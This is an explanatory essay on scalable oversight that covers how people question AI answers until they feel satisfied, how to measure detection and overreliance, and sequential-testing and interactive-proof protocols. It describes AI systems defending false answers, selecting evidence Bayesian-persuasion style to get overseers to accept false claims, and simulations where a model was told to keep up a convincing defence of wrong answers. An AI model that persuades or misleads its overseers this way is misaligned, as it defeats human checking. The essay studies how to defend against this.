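# Questioning an AI Until Satisfied: Error Detection, Overreliance and Oversight

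## What it means to question an AI until satisfied

People who use an AI system often cannot check its answers themselves, but they can ask what an answer is based on, how certain it is, and what supports the alternatives. When the replies seem good enough, they stop and decide whether to accept the answer. Anyone who does this is an overseer, whether a student using a chatbot or a specialist paid to grade a model's work. Researchers disagree about whether this questioning exposes the system's errors or mainly makes the overseer more confident in whatever the system said.

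*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) includes an exchange of this kind. A participant was asked which leadership style got the most work out of people in a 1939 experiment by Kurt Lewin and two colleagues. The options were laissez-faire, democratic, authoritarian, and a mix of laissez-faire and democratic. The participant could consult a chat assistant but had little means of checking its answers. They asked for a general account of the experiment, cleared the conversation, and asked whether it was true that laissez-faire leadership had produced the most work, then cleared it again and asked the same about authoritarian leadership. The assistant answered "false" to both questions and each time credited leaders who gave the group some autonomy. The participant chose "democratic", but the correct answer was "authoritarian".

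The participant had a reason to question the assistant this way. The researchers had advised participants to clear the conversation now and then, because the assistant tended to persist in a mistake once it had made one. But the replies were inconsistent. One ranked authoritarian leadership in the middle and laissez-faire last. The next ranked authoritarian leadership last and put a "participative" style first, which it distinguished from democratic leadership. The participant also never tested the democratic option with the same true-or-false question.

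The transcript does not show why the participant stopped there, but the pattern fits what we can call the satisfaction rule: keep asking questions until you feel convinced or feel you understand, then decide. Most people will recognise this rule from their own use of these systems.

### The parts of the practice

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, give a formal model of questioning that helps to break the rule into parts. The claim under review stays fixed, and the overseer picks a question from those they are able to pose. The AI's reply depends on the conversation so far and on a private state that the overseer cannot see, such as the model's weights and any documents it has retrieved. The overseer then runs a check, and a decision function returns accept, reject or ask again.

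The running example is a conference schedule that an AI system has drawn up and declared free of conflicts. The organizer notices that a speaker called Lee appears twice and asks whether Lee can attend both sessions, one from 10:00 to 10:30 and the other from 10:15 to 10:45. Comparing the two entries reveals the clash, whatever the AI replies. This is a diagnostic question, meaning one whose likely answer depends on whether the claim being checked is true.

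The question about authoritarian leadership was much weaker because the participant would have heard the same reply from a well-informed assistant as from a misinformed one. If democratic leadership really had produced the most work, a well-informed assistant would have called the authoritarian option false. The actual assistant was misinformed and also called it false. The participant had nothing outside the model to check that reply against, whereas the organizer had the recorded times.

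Zhang and colleagues also separate questions that test a claim from questions that only clarify it. Asking for an explanation of an entry in the schedule can show the organizer where to look next, but in their model it adds no evidence for acceptance. Under the satisfaction rule, either kind of question can end the questioning, because a clear explanation can produce the feeling of understanding just as well as a passed check can.

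The two approaches also differ in when questioning stops. In the model of Zhang and colleagues, the amount of evidence needed to accept a claim is fixed before questioning starts. The overseer rejects the claim as soon as one check fails, and rejects it by default if the rounds run out. Under stated conditions, this limits the chance of ever accepting a false claim. Someone who follows the satisfaction rule stops when they feel satisfied, and the replies they are examining can themselves change that feeling. The rule also leaves open what to do if they run out of questions and still have doubts.

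The hopeful prediction is that questioning an AI until satisfied will help people detect its errors. A wrong answer can conflict with other things the model has learned, and enough questions may reveal the conflict. Before running the experiment reported in *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) suspected that inconsistencies between a model's knowledge and its stated answer would show more easily when the answer was wrong.

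The rival prediction is that questioning produces only more trust. The AI's replies come from the same source as its original answer, and they can be equally fluent whether that answer is right or wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which users took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. If people judge replies this way, each further reply gives them another reason to believe the answer, whether or not it is right. Follow-up questions also don't prove that users are resisting an error. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes users who hesitated and asked more questions but still adopted the false content.

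### Set-ups for studying it

Much of the relevant research belongs to scalable oversight, the search for ways for people to supervise AI systems that know more or can do more than the people supervising them. Developers train language models partly on human ratings of their output. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, this training teaches models to sound truthful without necessarily being so.

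To test an oversight method, an experimenter needs to know the right answers while the overseer does not. In sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, the experimenter chooses a task on which the model is more capable than the participants but less capable than experts. Bowman and colleagues give the example of medical advice. People without medical training try to get reliable advice from a model that has learned both sound research and debunked claims, and clinicians take no part until they grade the result at the end. In practice, an answer key often replaces the experts, as it did in the leadership example.

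In consultancy, a single expert (a person or an AI) argues for one answer and takes questions from a judge, the usual name for the overseer in these experiments. The experimenters assign the expert the wrong answer half the time. Michael and colleagues chose this design as a bad case, in which the expert actively defends falsehoods. They let the judge decide when to end the session.

In open consultancy, the AI chooses which answer to defend. Roger (2024) introduced the term in *Open consultancy* to describe consultancy with an AI trained to make its answers and justifications as convincing as possible. The hope is that this training pushes even a deceptive model towards the truth wherever the truth is easier to argue for. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, use the term more loosely for any consultancy in which the model argues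 for the answer it would have given anyway.

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues proposed in 2018, two experts argue for opposing answers before a judge who knows less than they do. Each gains by exposing the other's false claims, so the judge does not have to think of every good question alone. The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie.

A judge in consultancy who always agrees with the expert is right half the time, which leaves plenty of room for questioning to help. Ordinary chatbot use looks most like open consultancy, where the AI chooses its own answers, so a judge who always agrees is right as often as the AI. If the AI is right 75% of the time, questioning improves accuracy only if the judge is right more often than that. Even accuracy is a poor guide to whether questioning helped.

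### What to measure

The detection rate is the share of the AI's wrong answers that the overseer rejects. The false rejection rate is the share of its correct answers that the overseer rejects. Overreliance means accepting a wrong answer, so if the overseer can only accept or reject, a detection rate of 40% means the overseer over-relies on the AI for the other 60% of wrong answers. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of how researchers measure reliance, insist on separating reliance from trust. Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire, and reliance is what the person does with the advice.

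Suppose 75 of 100 answers are right. Anna accepts all 100 and makes 75 correct decisions. Ben rejects 10 of the 25 wrong answers and 10 of the 75 right ones, so he also makes 75 correct decisions, 65 acceptances and 10 rejections, but only he has detected any errors. Half of the answers he rejects are wrong, compared with a quarter of the whole set, so his rejections show which answers are more likely to be wrong. If someone better informed can recheck those answers, his work is much more useful than Anna's.

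Now suppose long conversations with the AI make Ben more trusting, and he rejects only 5 wrong answers and 4 right ones from a comparable set.

| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected (of 25) | Right answers rejected (of 75) | Detection rate | False rejection rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 75% |
| Ben | 10 | 10 | 40% | 13% | 75% |
| Ben, more trusting | 5 | 4 | 20% | 5% | 76% |

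His accuracy has gone up by a point, but he now lets through 20 wrong answers, up from 15. A study that reported only accuracy would show a small benefit from questioning. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* that the same gain in accuracy can come from adopting correct advice more often or from telling correct and incorrect advice apart.

The arithmetic behind this is short. If *r* is the share of the AI's answers that are right, *D* the detection rate and *F* the false rejection rate, then

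accuracy = *r*(1 − *F*) + (1 − *r*)*D*.

Agreeing every time gives *r*. To beat that, an overseer needs (1 − *r*)*D* to exceed *rF*, which only means catching more wrong answers than they throw away right ones. With an AI that is right 75% of the time, the detection rate must be more than three times the false rejection rate. At 95% it must be more than nineteen times as high: an overseer who catches two of the five wrong answers gains nothing in accuracy if they also reject two of the 95 right ones. So the better the AI, the more accuracy rewards an overseer for not looking. (All this assumes that rejecting a wrong answer counts as a correct decision. With two options it does, since the other must be right. With four, as in the leadership question, an overseer can reject the wrong answer and still pick another wrong one.)

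The detection rate is not enough on its own either, because a person who rejects everything has a perfect one. Signal detection theory, a standard tool for studying perception, combines the two rates, and *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies it to checking AI-assisted work. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is *z*(*D*) − *z*(*F*), where *z* converts a share into the matching point on a standard normal curve. It is zero for someone who rejects right and wrong answers at the same rate. A second number, the criterion, measures how readily the person rejects answers, right or wrong. Overreliance then means having a criterion that accepts answers too readily for the stakes. Ben's sensitivity fell from about 0.86 to about 0.77 after he grew more trusting, while his criterion moved much further, towards acceptance.

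Other work makes the same distinction in different terms. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates how often people follow an AI from how well they tell cases apart. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) also uses signal detection but reverses the labels, so following correct advice is a hit and following incorrect advice is a false alarm. Published figures are usually easy to convert. For example, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that people adopted a model's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong. That gives a false rejection rate of 23% and a detection rate of 39%.

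Calibration is how closely someone's stated confidence matches how often they are right. Someone who says "80% sure" about fifty answers should be right on forty of them. Bowman and colleagues sorted answers into five levels of confidence and averaged the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy across the levels. Good calibration is useful, but it doesn't show that someone can detect errors. Anna could say she was 75% sure of each of the 100 answers and be perfectly calibrated without telling any right answer from a wrong one.

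### Telling the two predictions apart

Measuring the overseer's belief in the AI's answer before and after questioning, separately for right and wrong answers, shows whether questioning improves detection or only adds trust. If questioning helps overseers tell right answers from wrong ones, their belief should rise for right answers and fall for wrong ones. If it only adds trust, belief should rise by about as much for both. Questioning could also make overseers more suspicious of all answers, so that belief falls for both. This would raise the detection rate without making them any better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

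Mixed results are harder to interpret. An overseer might start out 60% confident in every answer and accept only those she is at least 75% sure of. After questioning, she might be 90% confident in the right answers and 80% confident in the wrong ones. She can now tell them apart slightly, but she also accepts all the wrong answers, where before she accepted none. A study needs to measure both her confidence and her decisions, because her confidence alone would make this look like progress, and her decisions alone wouldn't show that she had learned anything.

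Recchia and colleagues come close to the measurement described here. They gave each participant four questions, three of which the model answered correctly, and recorded the probability participants assigned to the model's own answer before and after a conversation with it. They compared the changes in log-odds, which for a probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). On that scale, a move from 50% to 75% is as large as one from 75% to 90%, since each triples the odds.

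However, their first reading came before participants had any contact with the model, so the change combines the effect of learning the model's answer with the effect of questioning the model about it. Much of the wider literature has the same problem. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 had people decide alone, then see the AI's advice, then decide again. This design is useful because it shows whether a person followed the advice or had already reached the same view. But to isolate the effect of questioning, an experimenter would need another reading after the overseer sees the answer and before the first question, or a comparison group that sees the answer but cannot ask about it.

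## Theory: when stopping at a level of confidence limits error

Statisticians have long studied a close counterpart of the satisfaction rule. An inspector who tests items from a factory batch one at a time can stop as soon as the results convince her, without fixing the number of tests in advance, and still limit the chance that she passes a bad batch. Abraham Wald (1945) worked out the theory of such tests in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. Asking until convinced is therefore sound in principle, but the theory requires confidence to grow no faster than the evidence justifies. Someone questioning an AI can easily break that condition.

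### What a reply is worth

Suppose an overseer questions an AI system about a claim it has made. The likelihood ratio of a reply is its probability if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. If the AI gives a reassuring reply 90% of the time when its claim is true and 60% of the time when it is false, a reassuring reply has a ratio of 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. If all its other replies are evasive or inconsistent, a reply of that kind has a ratio of 0.1/0.4, or 0.25.

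Under Bayes' rule, the overseer multiplies her odds by the ratio of each reply. If she starts out 75% sure of the claim, her odds are 3 to 1. One reassuring reply raises them to 4.5 to 1, or 82%, while one evasive reply lowers them to 0.75 to 1, or 43%. She can multiply the ratios of successive replies as long as she works out each one given the conversation so far. A reply that only repeats an earlier one has a ratio close to 1, because she would probably have got the repetition whether or not the claim was true.

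To be 95% sure, she needs odds of 19 to 1, so the running product of the ratios must reach 19/3, or 6.33. Four reassuring replies in a row bring it to 5.06. A fifth brings it to 7.59, so she stops there, about 96% sure.

### The limit on false acceptance

Wald showed that if the claim is false, the chance that the running product ever reaches a level *c* is at most 1/*c*, however many questions she asks. The proof is short. Take any sequence of replies that brings the product to *c* for the first time. Because the product is itself a ratio of probabilities, that sequence is at least *c* times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. Now add up all such sequences. Their total probability if the claim is true cannot exceed 1, so their total probability if it is false cannot exceed 1/*c*:

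P(product reaches *c*, if false) ≤ P(product reaches *c*, if true)/*c* ≤ 1/*c*.

This does not require the number of questions to be planned in advance. The overseer can choose each question after reading the last reply, and she can stop at any time. Stopping early only makes her less likely to reach *c*.

On a false claim, the AI in the example gives a reassuring reply 60% of the time and an evasive one 40% of the time, so the ratio averages 0.6 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 1. The product therefore behaves like the money of a gambler who makes only fair bets. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) notes that such a gambler has at most an even chance of ever doubling her money. The general result is Ville's inequality, which *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) traces to work that Jean Ville published in 1939. *Hypothesis testing with e-values*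 (2024) describes it as a version of Markov's inequality that covers all times at once. Under Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative and averages 1 is at least *c* no more than 1/*c* of the time.

The overseer doesn't need the exact ratios. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) gives a weaker condition. The factor she multiplies by must never be negative and, when the claim is false, must average no more than 1 given everything seen so far. If she gives replies less credit than they deserve, she will need more questions, but the limit still holds.

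In the example, *c* is 6.33, so she accepts at most 3/19, or 15.8%, of false claims. The actual figure is about 14%, because the product usually overshoots 6.33. Out of 100 claims, 75 of them true, a patient overseer eventually accepts all the true ones and at most four of the 25 false ones. Her detection rate is at least 84%, and about 95% or more of what she accepts is true.

That ceiling depends heavily on how much she trusted the AI to begin with.

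| Belief before questioning | Product needed to reach 95% | Ceiling on false claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 19 | 5.3% |
| 75% | 6.33 | 15.8% |
| 90% | 2.11 | 47.4% |
| 95% | 1 | 100% |

If her starting belief is accurate, at least 95% of the claims she accepts are true in every row, but the share of errors she catches varies. An overseer who starts at 95% has no reason to ask anything, so she accepts every false claim. An overseer who starts at 90% and wants to accept no more than 5% of false claims must keep asking until the product reaches 20, when she is about 99.4% sure.

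She also has to keep to the level she chose. If she starts out 75% sure and aims for 95%, then gets tired and settles for 85%, the product she needs drops from 6.33 to 1.89. Two reassuring replies are then enough, and the ceiling on false acceptance rises to 53%.

Wald's test also has a lower level, at which the questioner rejects the claim. The proof works the same way with true and false exchanged, so a questioner who rejects once the product falls to 1/20 rejects at most 5% of true claims. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average. The satisfaction rule has no lower level, so a questioner who follows it may keep asking indefinitely about a claim she should have rejected.

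### When replies reassure whether or not the claim is true

Now suppose the AI gives a reassuring reply every time, whether its claim is true or false. The correct ratio is 1, so the overseer should stay at 75% however many replies she gets. But she finds the replies convincing and assigns each a ratio of 1.5. After five replies she is about 96% sure of every claim and accepts it. Her detection rate is zero and her accuracy is 75%, the same as if she had asked nothing.

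This can happen even when the replies are informative. Suppose the AI reassures her 90% of the time when the claim is true and 80% of the time when it is false. The correct ratios are 1.125 for a reassuring reply and 0.5 for an evasive one, but she goes on using 1.5 and 0.25. In a typical run of ten replies about a false claim, eight are reassuring and two are evasive, which multiplies her product by 1.5⁸ × 0.25², or about 1.6. Her confidence therefore tends to rise even though the claim is false. If she has no lower level of confidence at which she gives up, and she keeps asking for long enough, she will accept practically every false claim, with evasive replies only delaying this.

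This bears on an old dispute about whether the rule for ending an experiment affects the strength of its evidence. *The Stopping Rule Principle and Confirmational Reliability* (Fletcher, 2023) gives the example of someone who catches fruit flies to find out whether white and red eyes are equally common, and ends up with nine white-eyed flies and three red-eyed ones. If the two colors are equally common, the chance of catching at least nine white-eyed flies is about 7% under a plan to catch twelve flies, and about 3% under a plan to stop at the third red-eyed fly. Only the second plan gives a significant result at the usual 5% level, although the flies are the same. Common Bayesian measures of evidence give the same result under both plans. Edwards and colleagues, whom Fletcher quotes, concluded in 1963 that no plan is needed: "You may stop when tired, when interrupted by your telephone".

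Fletcher objects that anyone who ignores stopping rules must sometimes accept strong support from an experiment that was likely to produce it even if the hypothesis was false. Critics call this reasoning to a foregone conclusion. The objection has limited force against an overseer who knows the true ratios, because a false claim has at most a 15.8% chance of reaching 95% confidence, whenever she stops. It applies fully to an overseer who assigns every empty reply a ratio of 1.5, because a false claim is then certain to reach that level.

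Stopping when confident is safe only if the confidence comes from diagnostic evidence. An overseer who has heard five empty reassurances can have asked as many questions, and feel as sure, as one who has weighed good evidence. An overseer could check which kind of evidence is convincing her by questioning the AI about claims that someone else knows to be false and seeing how often she ends up believing them.

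### When an informed party chooses what to reveal

The AI's replies in these examples follow fixed habits, but a party with a stake in the decision might select the evidence that best serves its interests. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, analyse this with a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge initially puts the probability of guilt at 30% and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses the investigation, including whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order, and must report the outcome in full.

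With no investigation, the judge always acquits. If the investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor gets more convictions from an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates 30 who are guilty and 30 who are innocent. The judge knows how the investigation works, so she correctly concludes that an incriminated defendant is 50% likely to be guilty, and she convicts all 60.

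The ceiling from sequential testing gives the same number. The judge starts with odds of guilt of 3 to 7 and needs a ratio of 7/3 to reach even odds, so she convicts at most 3/7 of the innocent. The prosecutor achieves that limit. He cannot exceed it because a rational listener's beliefs must average out to where they began. The judge is 50% sure of guilt 60% of the time and certain of innocence 40% of the time, which averages to her starting belief of 30%.

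An AI that selects what to show in order to get its claims accepted could do the same to an overseer who starts at 75% confidence and accepts at 95%. It could get her to accept every true claim and 3 in 19 (15.8%) of the false ones, which is the most false claims any selection could get her to accept. She would accept about 79 claims in 100 and correctly reject the other 21.

This protects the overseer from being misled on average, but it doesn't guarantee that she benefits. The judge makes the just decision 70% of the time with the prosecutor's evidence, but she would do equally well by acquitting everyone. The same is true of the overseer. Her 95% standard makes sense if accepting a false claim is nineteen times as bad as rejecting a true one, or a loss of nineteen points compared with one. If she rejects all 100 claims, she loses 75 points, because 75 of them are true. If she relies on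 the AI's selected evidence, she accepts about four false claims and again loses about 75 points, so the persuader gets all the gain.

This protection against error depends on two assumptions that rarely hold for someone using a chatbot. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the listener sees how the sender designed the evidence, and the sender can't distort or hide the result. An overseer who doesn't know how the AI picks its replies can't work out their likelihood ratios, and she may never learn what the AI left out, though in a debate the opponent has a reason to tell her.

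### A protocol that counts only checks

Zhang and colleagues' protocol doesn't require the overseer to know the AI's habits. She counts a check as evidence only if she can justify, from the task itself, how likely it is to expose a false claim.

1. The overseer fixes the claim, the greatest chance δ of accepting a false claim that she will tolerate, and the maximum number of rounds. Her threshold for acceptance is 1/δ, so a tolerance of 5% gives a threshold of 20.
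2. The AI presents its answer. The overseer must challenge it at least once, however good it looks.
3. The AI responds to the challenge, and she carries out a prescribed check. Before the round begins she has a figure *q*, the greatest chance that a false claim would pass.
4. If the check fails, she rejects the claim at once. If it passes, she multiplies her score, which started at 1, by 1/*q*.
5. She accepts when the score reaches the threshold and otherwise asks again. If the rounds run out first, she rejects.

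The score is a running product to which Ville's inequality applies. When the claim is false, the score rises by a factor of 1/*q* with probability at most *q* and otherwise drops to zero, so it doesn't grow on average. Zhang and colleagues stress that the score is not the probability that the claim is true, and it doesn't depend on the overseer's prior belief.

People also make mistakes when they check, and the overseer must assume that a false claim passes whenever she errs. If *c* is now the minimum probability that she carries out a check correctly, she replaces *q* with 1 − *c*(1 − *q*). For example, if false claims pass a correctly performed check half the time, and she performs it correctly nine times in ten, she must assume they pass 55% of the time.

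Zhang and colleagues prove a soundness theorem under which the chance that the overseer ever accepts a given false claim is at most δ, whatever strategy the AI uses and however it adapts to her questions. The AI's persuasiveness doesn't matter, because persuasion earns no points. But the theorem requires the figures for *q* and *c* to hold after every possible conversation, including those in which the AI gives accurate records in a form that makes the comparison harder. A success rate averaged over many people and tasks does not establish that.

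Their completeness theorem concerns true claims. Let *a* be the least chance that an honest AI gives a reply good enough to pass a correctly executed check. If *K* passed checks are enough to reach the threshold, the overseer accepts a true claim with probability at least

*a*₁*c*₁ × *a*₂*c*₂ × … × *a*ₖ*c*ₖ, where *k* = *K*.

Soundness holds against a dishonest AI, but this guarantee needs an honest and competent one.

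### What the guarantee costs

Their conference schedule shows where *q* can come from. Before the conversation starts, the organizer lists every requirement for a conflict-free schedule. Speakers and rooms must be free at the times given, according to the records, and no speaker or room can be booked for two sessions at once. In each round, she draws a requirement at random from the full list, asks the AI for the relevant entries, and compares them with the fixed records.

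Suppose the list has 20 requirements and the schedule violates one. A random draw misses the violation 95% of the time. If she may draw the same requirement more than once, the faulty schedule has a 5.1% chance (0.95⁵⁸) of passing 58 checks and a 4.9% chance (0.95⁵⁹) of passing 59. So she needs 59 passed checks to bring the chance of false acceptance below 5%.

That is a lot of work for a list of 20. If she never repeated a requirement, 19 checks would bring the chance down to exactly 5%, and the twentieth would bring it to zero. Drawing with repetition keeps *q* the same in every round, which makes the proof simple, but it is a poor method for a short list. Long lists take even more work. Zhang and colleagues calculate that an organizer who has 100 requirements and checks correctly 90% of the time needs more than 300 passed checks, far beyond their budget of 20 rounds.

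Random checks catch errors much more reliably when each one tests a large part of the claim. To check whether one matrix is the product of two others, a person can multiply all three by a random list of zeros and ones and compare the results. A wrong product passes this check at most half the time. In an example by Zhang and colleagues, five such checks limit false acceptance to 3.3%, with some allowance for human slips. Multiplying the matrices out in full would catch every error if done perfectly, but they assume that a person slips more often on the longer task, so the limit on false acceptance rises to 6.2%. Halving the mental load they assume for the long task lowers that limit to 3.4%, which also meets the 5% target. The case for splitting up the work therefore depends on a number they chose for illustration.

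Clarifying questions don't count as evidence because a false claim can survive them every time. The AI can explain what a session is about whether or not the schedule has a conflict, so *q* is 1, yet the question still uses up a round. Follow-ups that pursue a suspicion don't automatically count either, since the AI's replies may have steered the organizer towards a harmless entry. They can still expose an error, and one conflict is enough to refute the claim. To keep her guarantee while following her suspicions, she can reserve a fixed share of rounds for random draws. If half the rounds are random, she needs 119 passed checks for the list of 20 instead of 59.

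More checks also make it more likely that a true claim will be rejected. Each check is another chance for the AI to cite the wrong record or for the organizer to misread the times, and a single failure means rejection. Suppose the organizer never makes a mistake and the AI gives a usable reply 99% of the time. The completeness theorem then guarantees that a faultless schedule is accepted with probability 0.99⁵⁹, or about 55%. To raise that to 95%, the AI's replies would have to be usable more than 99.9% of the time. The tolerance for false acceptance thus sets a minimum number of checks, and the tolerance for false rejection sets a maximum. When checks are strong and mistakes are rare, the minimum is well below the maximum. In one example by Zhang and colleagues, a false claim passes a correct check 20% of the time and the person checks correctly about 98% of the time. Any number of checks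 from three to eleven keeps false acceptance within 10% and false rejection within 20%. When checks are weak, there may be no number that satisfies both limits.

A rejection under this protocol doesn't show that the claim is false, and an overseer may well ask the AI to revise its answer and try again. But the theorem covers only one review of one fixed claim. If the AI produced ten faulty schedules in a row and each had an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passed would be about 40%.

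### Simulations with models in place of people

Zhang and colleagues also report simulations in which one language model answered a question and another challenged the answer before accepting or rejecting it. They used the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond and 513 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which is harder. The table shows how often the questioning model accepted an answer that the other model never changed, and the likelihood ratio of acceptance calculated from those rates.

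| Answering model / questioning model | Questions | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 / Haiku 4.5 | GPQA Diamond | 14.9% | 66.9% | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.4 / GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA Diamond | 4.4% | 54.2% | 12.2 |
| Sonnet 4.6 / Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 32.1% | 25.0% | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.5 / Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 36.9% | 73.5% | 2.0 |

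On the science questions, Haiku's acceptance of an answer was good evidence that it was right. On the harder exam, acceptance was no evidence that an answer was right and perhaps slight evidence that it was wrong, though that difference may be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku lacked the knowledge to check the difficult claims and challenged only the parts it partly understood.

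They also told Sonnet to defend wrong answers to the science questions, and Haiku accepted 12 of 198. When they also told Sonnet that its questioner was a smaller model and instructed it to keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 18, an increase that could be noise.

None of this tests the theorems, because the questioning models carried out no prescribed checks and kept no score. They decided for themselves when they had heard enough, which is closer to the satisfaction rule than to the protocol. The simulations also can't supply the missing probability that a person carries out a check correctly, because a model that reads a transcript doesn't reproduce human attention, fatigue or sense of responsibility. To measure it, Zhang and colleagues propose giving people the same claims and the same total time under three arrangements: one complete review, a series of small checks on evidence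 laid out in advance, and the same small checks with the AI supplying evidence on request. Comparing the last two would show whether the conversation itself helps or whether people would do just as well with the evidence in front of them.

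## Psychology experiments on feeling satisfied and on questioning people

An overseer who stops asking questions when she feels convinced assumes that this feeling reflects the evidence. Psychologists have tested whether such feelings do, mostly in experiments without AI. Some studied the sense of understanding that comes with an explanation, and others studied when people stop searching. Experiments on lying came closest to the overseer's situation, because participants questioned another person and then decided whether to believe them.

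### The feeling of understanding

In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published a series of experiments on how well people think they understand everyday things. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later paper on the effect they found, describes the procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and then rated how well they understood how 48 items worked, such as zippers and can openers. Next they wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of the items. They also answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again.

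People rated their understanding of an item lower after trying to explain it. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for facts such as national capitals, procedures such as cooking pasta, or film plots. Körner, Schütz and Petersen found the illusion for devices again in three preregistered studies with 607 people (*It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, 2024).

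Someone who questions an AI system rarely has to write out the steps of an explanation, the test that exposed the illusion of understanding, because the AI writes them out. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, an essay that mentions AI among the sources people rely on, conjectures that the illusion grows when people overestimate a source's knowledge or mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one.

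Meyers, Budge and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that explaining one thing also lowers people's confidence about unrelated things. The usual account is that writing an explanation reveals gaps in what a person knows about that item, but this doesn't fully explain why confidence about other items also falls. One possible remedy is to have overseers explain the AI's answer in their own words, but if this mainly makes them humbler, they will doubt right answers along with wrong ones.

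In *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* (2002), the philosopher of science Trout argues that the feeling of understanding misleads scientists as well. People accept an explanation partly because it "feels right", which is a good reason only if the feeling accompanies accurate explanations more often than inaccurate ones. Trout thinks that in many cases the feeling comes from two biases that have little to do with accuracy.

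One is hindsight bias. Before President Nixon travelled to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Beyth asked people how likely various outcomes were, including a meeting with Mao. Later they asked the same people to recall their estimates. People remembered their forecasts as more accurate than they were, and after three to six months 84% of them showed the bias. Explanations also come after the event, when the outcome already looks inevitable. Trout worries that people mistake this sense of inevitability for understanding and regard their search as complete.

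The other is overconfidence. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked people about the most frequent causes of death and the odds that their answers were right. When people gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right 73% of the time. At odds between 10,000 to 1 and a million to 1, they were right between 85% and 90% of the time. Trout suggests that the settled feeling that comes with overconfidence may prompt people to stop considering alternatives.

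These figures show very poor calibration. An overseer who accepted answers only at 100 to 1 would expect about one error in a hundred and get 27. But people who felt surer were right more often, so the figures don't show that the feeling is worthless. They also come from factual questions. Trout sees no reason why explanations should be different, but that is an assumption. His other main source is the history of science, where Galen and the alchemists presumably had the feeling about wrong explanations, but Darwin also had it about a right one, calling his explanation of the origin of species "so satisfactory".

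Trout accepts that the feeling sometimes accompanies the truth, but he argues that people can judge their own accuracy only when they already have a good theory of the subject. The philosopher Henk de Regt read him as dismissing understanding altogether, which Trout called a fundamental misinterpretation in his reply, *Paying the Price for a Theory of Explanation*. Even the narrower claim is a problem for an overseer, because she turns to the AI on subjects where she has no good theory of her own.

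### What makes an explanation satisfying

Liquin and Lombrozo (2022), in *Motivated to learn*, had people read answers to questions such as why some stars explode, rate how satisfying each answer was, and say how much they had learned from it. Satisfaction rose with how much people thought they had learned, but was much less closely related to how much they had actually learned. In one study, 396 people each read a textbook explanation and then took a four-question test on it, and their scores did not predict their satisfaction. In another, 320 people tried to reproduce explanations from memory. They had found the explanations they recalled more accurately slightly more satisfying, but had rated even those they completely forgot only about half a point lower on a seven-point scale.

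The best evidence that satisfaction tracks quality comes from a study in which 525 people read explanations of findings in physics and psychology. Some explanations were good, and others failed to answer the question, for instance because they were circular. Some of each kind also contained technical detail from a more basic science, such as neuroscience in an explanation of a psychological effect. Experts had confirmed that this detail explained nothing further. Readers found the good explanations more satisfying than the bad ones by 0.46 standard deviations, more than four times the 0.10 by which the useless detail raised satisfaction.

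Readers said that the padded explanations had taught them more about the thing being explained, and statistically this belief accounted for the padding's whole effect on satisfaction. But they remembered the padded explanations no better than the unpadded ones.

This moderately supports the satisfaction rule, but the bad explanations had a fault that a careful reader could see without knowing the subject. An AI's answer can address the question, name a mechanism, avoid circularity and still be false. Liquin and Lombrozo didn't compare true explanations with false ones that were equally well constructed. Their results suggest that an overseer's dissatisfaction can be a sign that a reply is empty, but they give her much less reason to expect that she will feel dissatisfied with a false one.

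Liquin and Lombrozo also changed people's satisfaction without changing the explanations. They gave 204 people a sham test that supposedly identified which explanations suited them, then labelled explanations at random with the test's predictions. Readers found an explanation more satisfying, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, when the label predicted that they would learn a lot from it. They thought they had learned more when the label predicted high satisfaction. If made-up test results can have these effects, an AI's reputation for being right might have them too.

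A person who is satisfied with an answer may well keep asking questions. Liquin and Lombrozo found that people were less curious about a question after reading an answer to it, but the drop was no larger for those who were more satisfied with the answer. The more satisfied readers were also more curious about related follow-up questions. The experiment recorded only ratings of curiosity, so nobody had to decide whether to go on asking.

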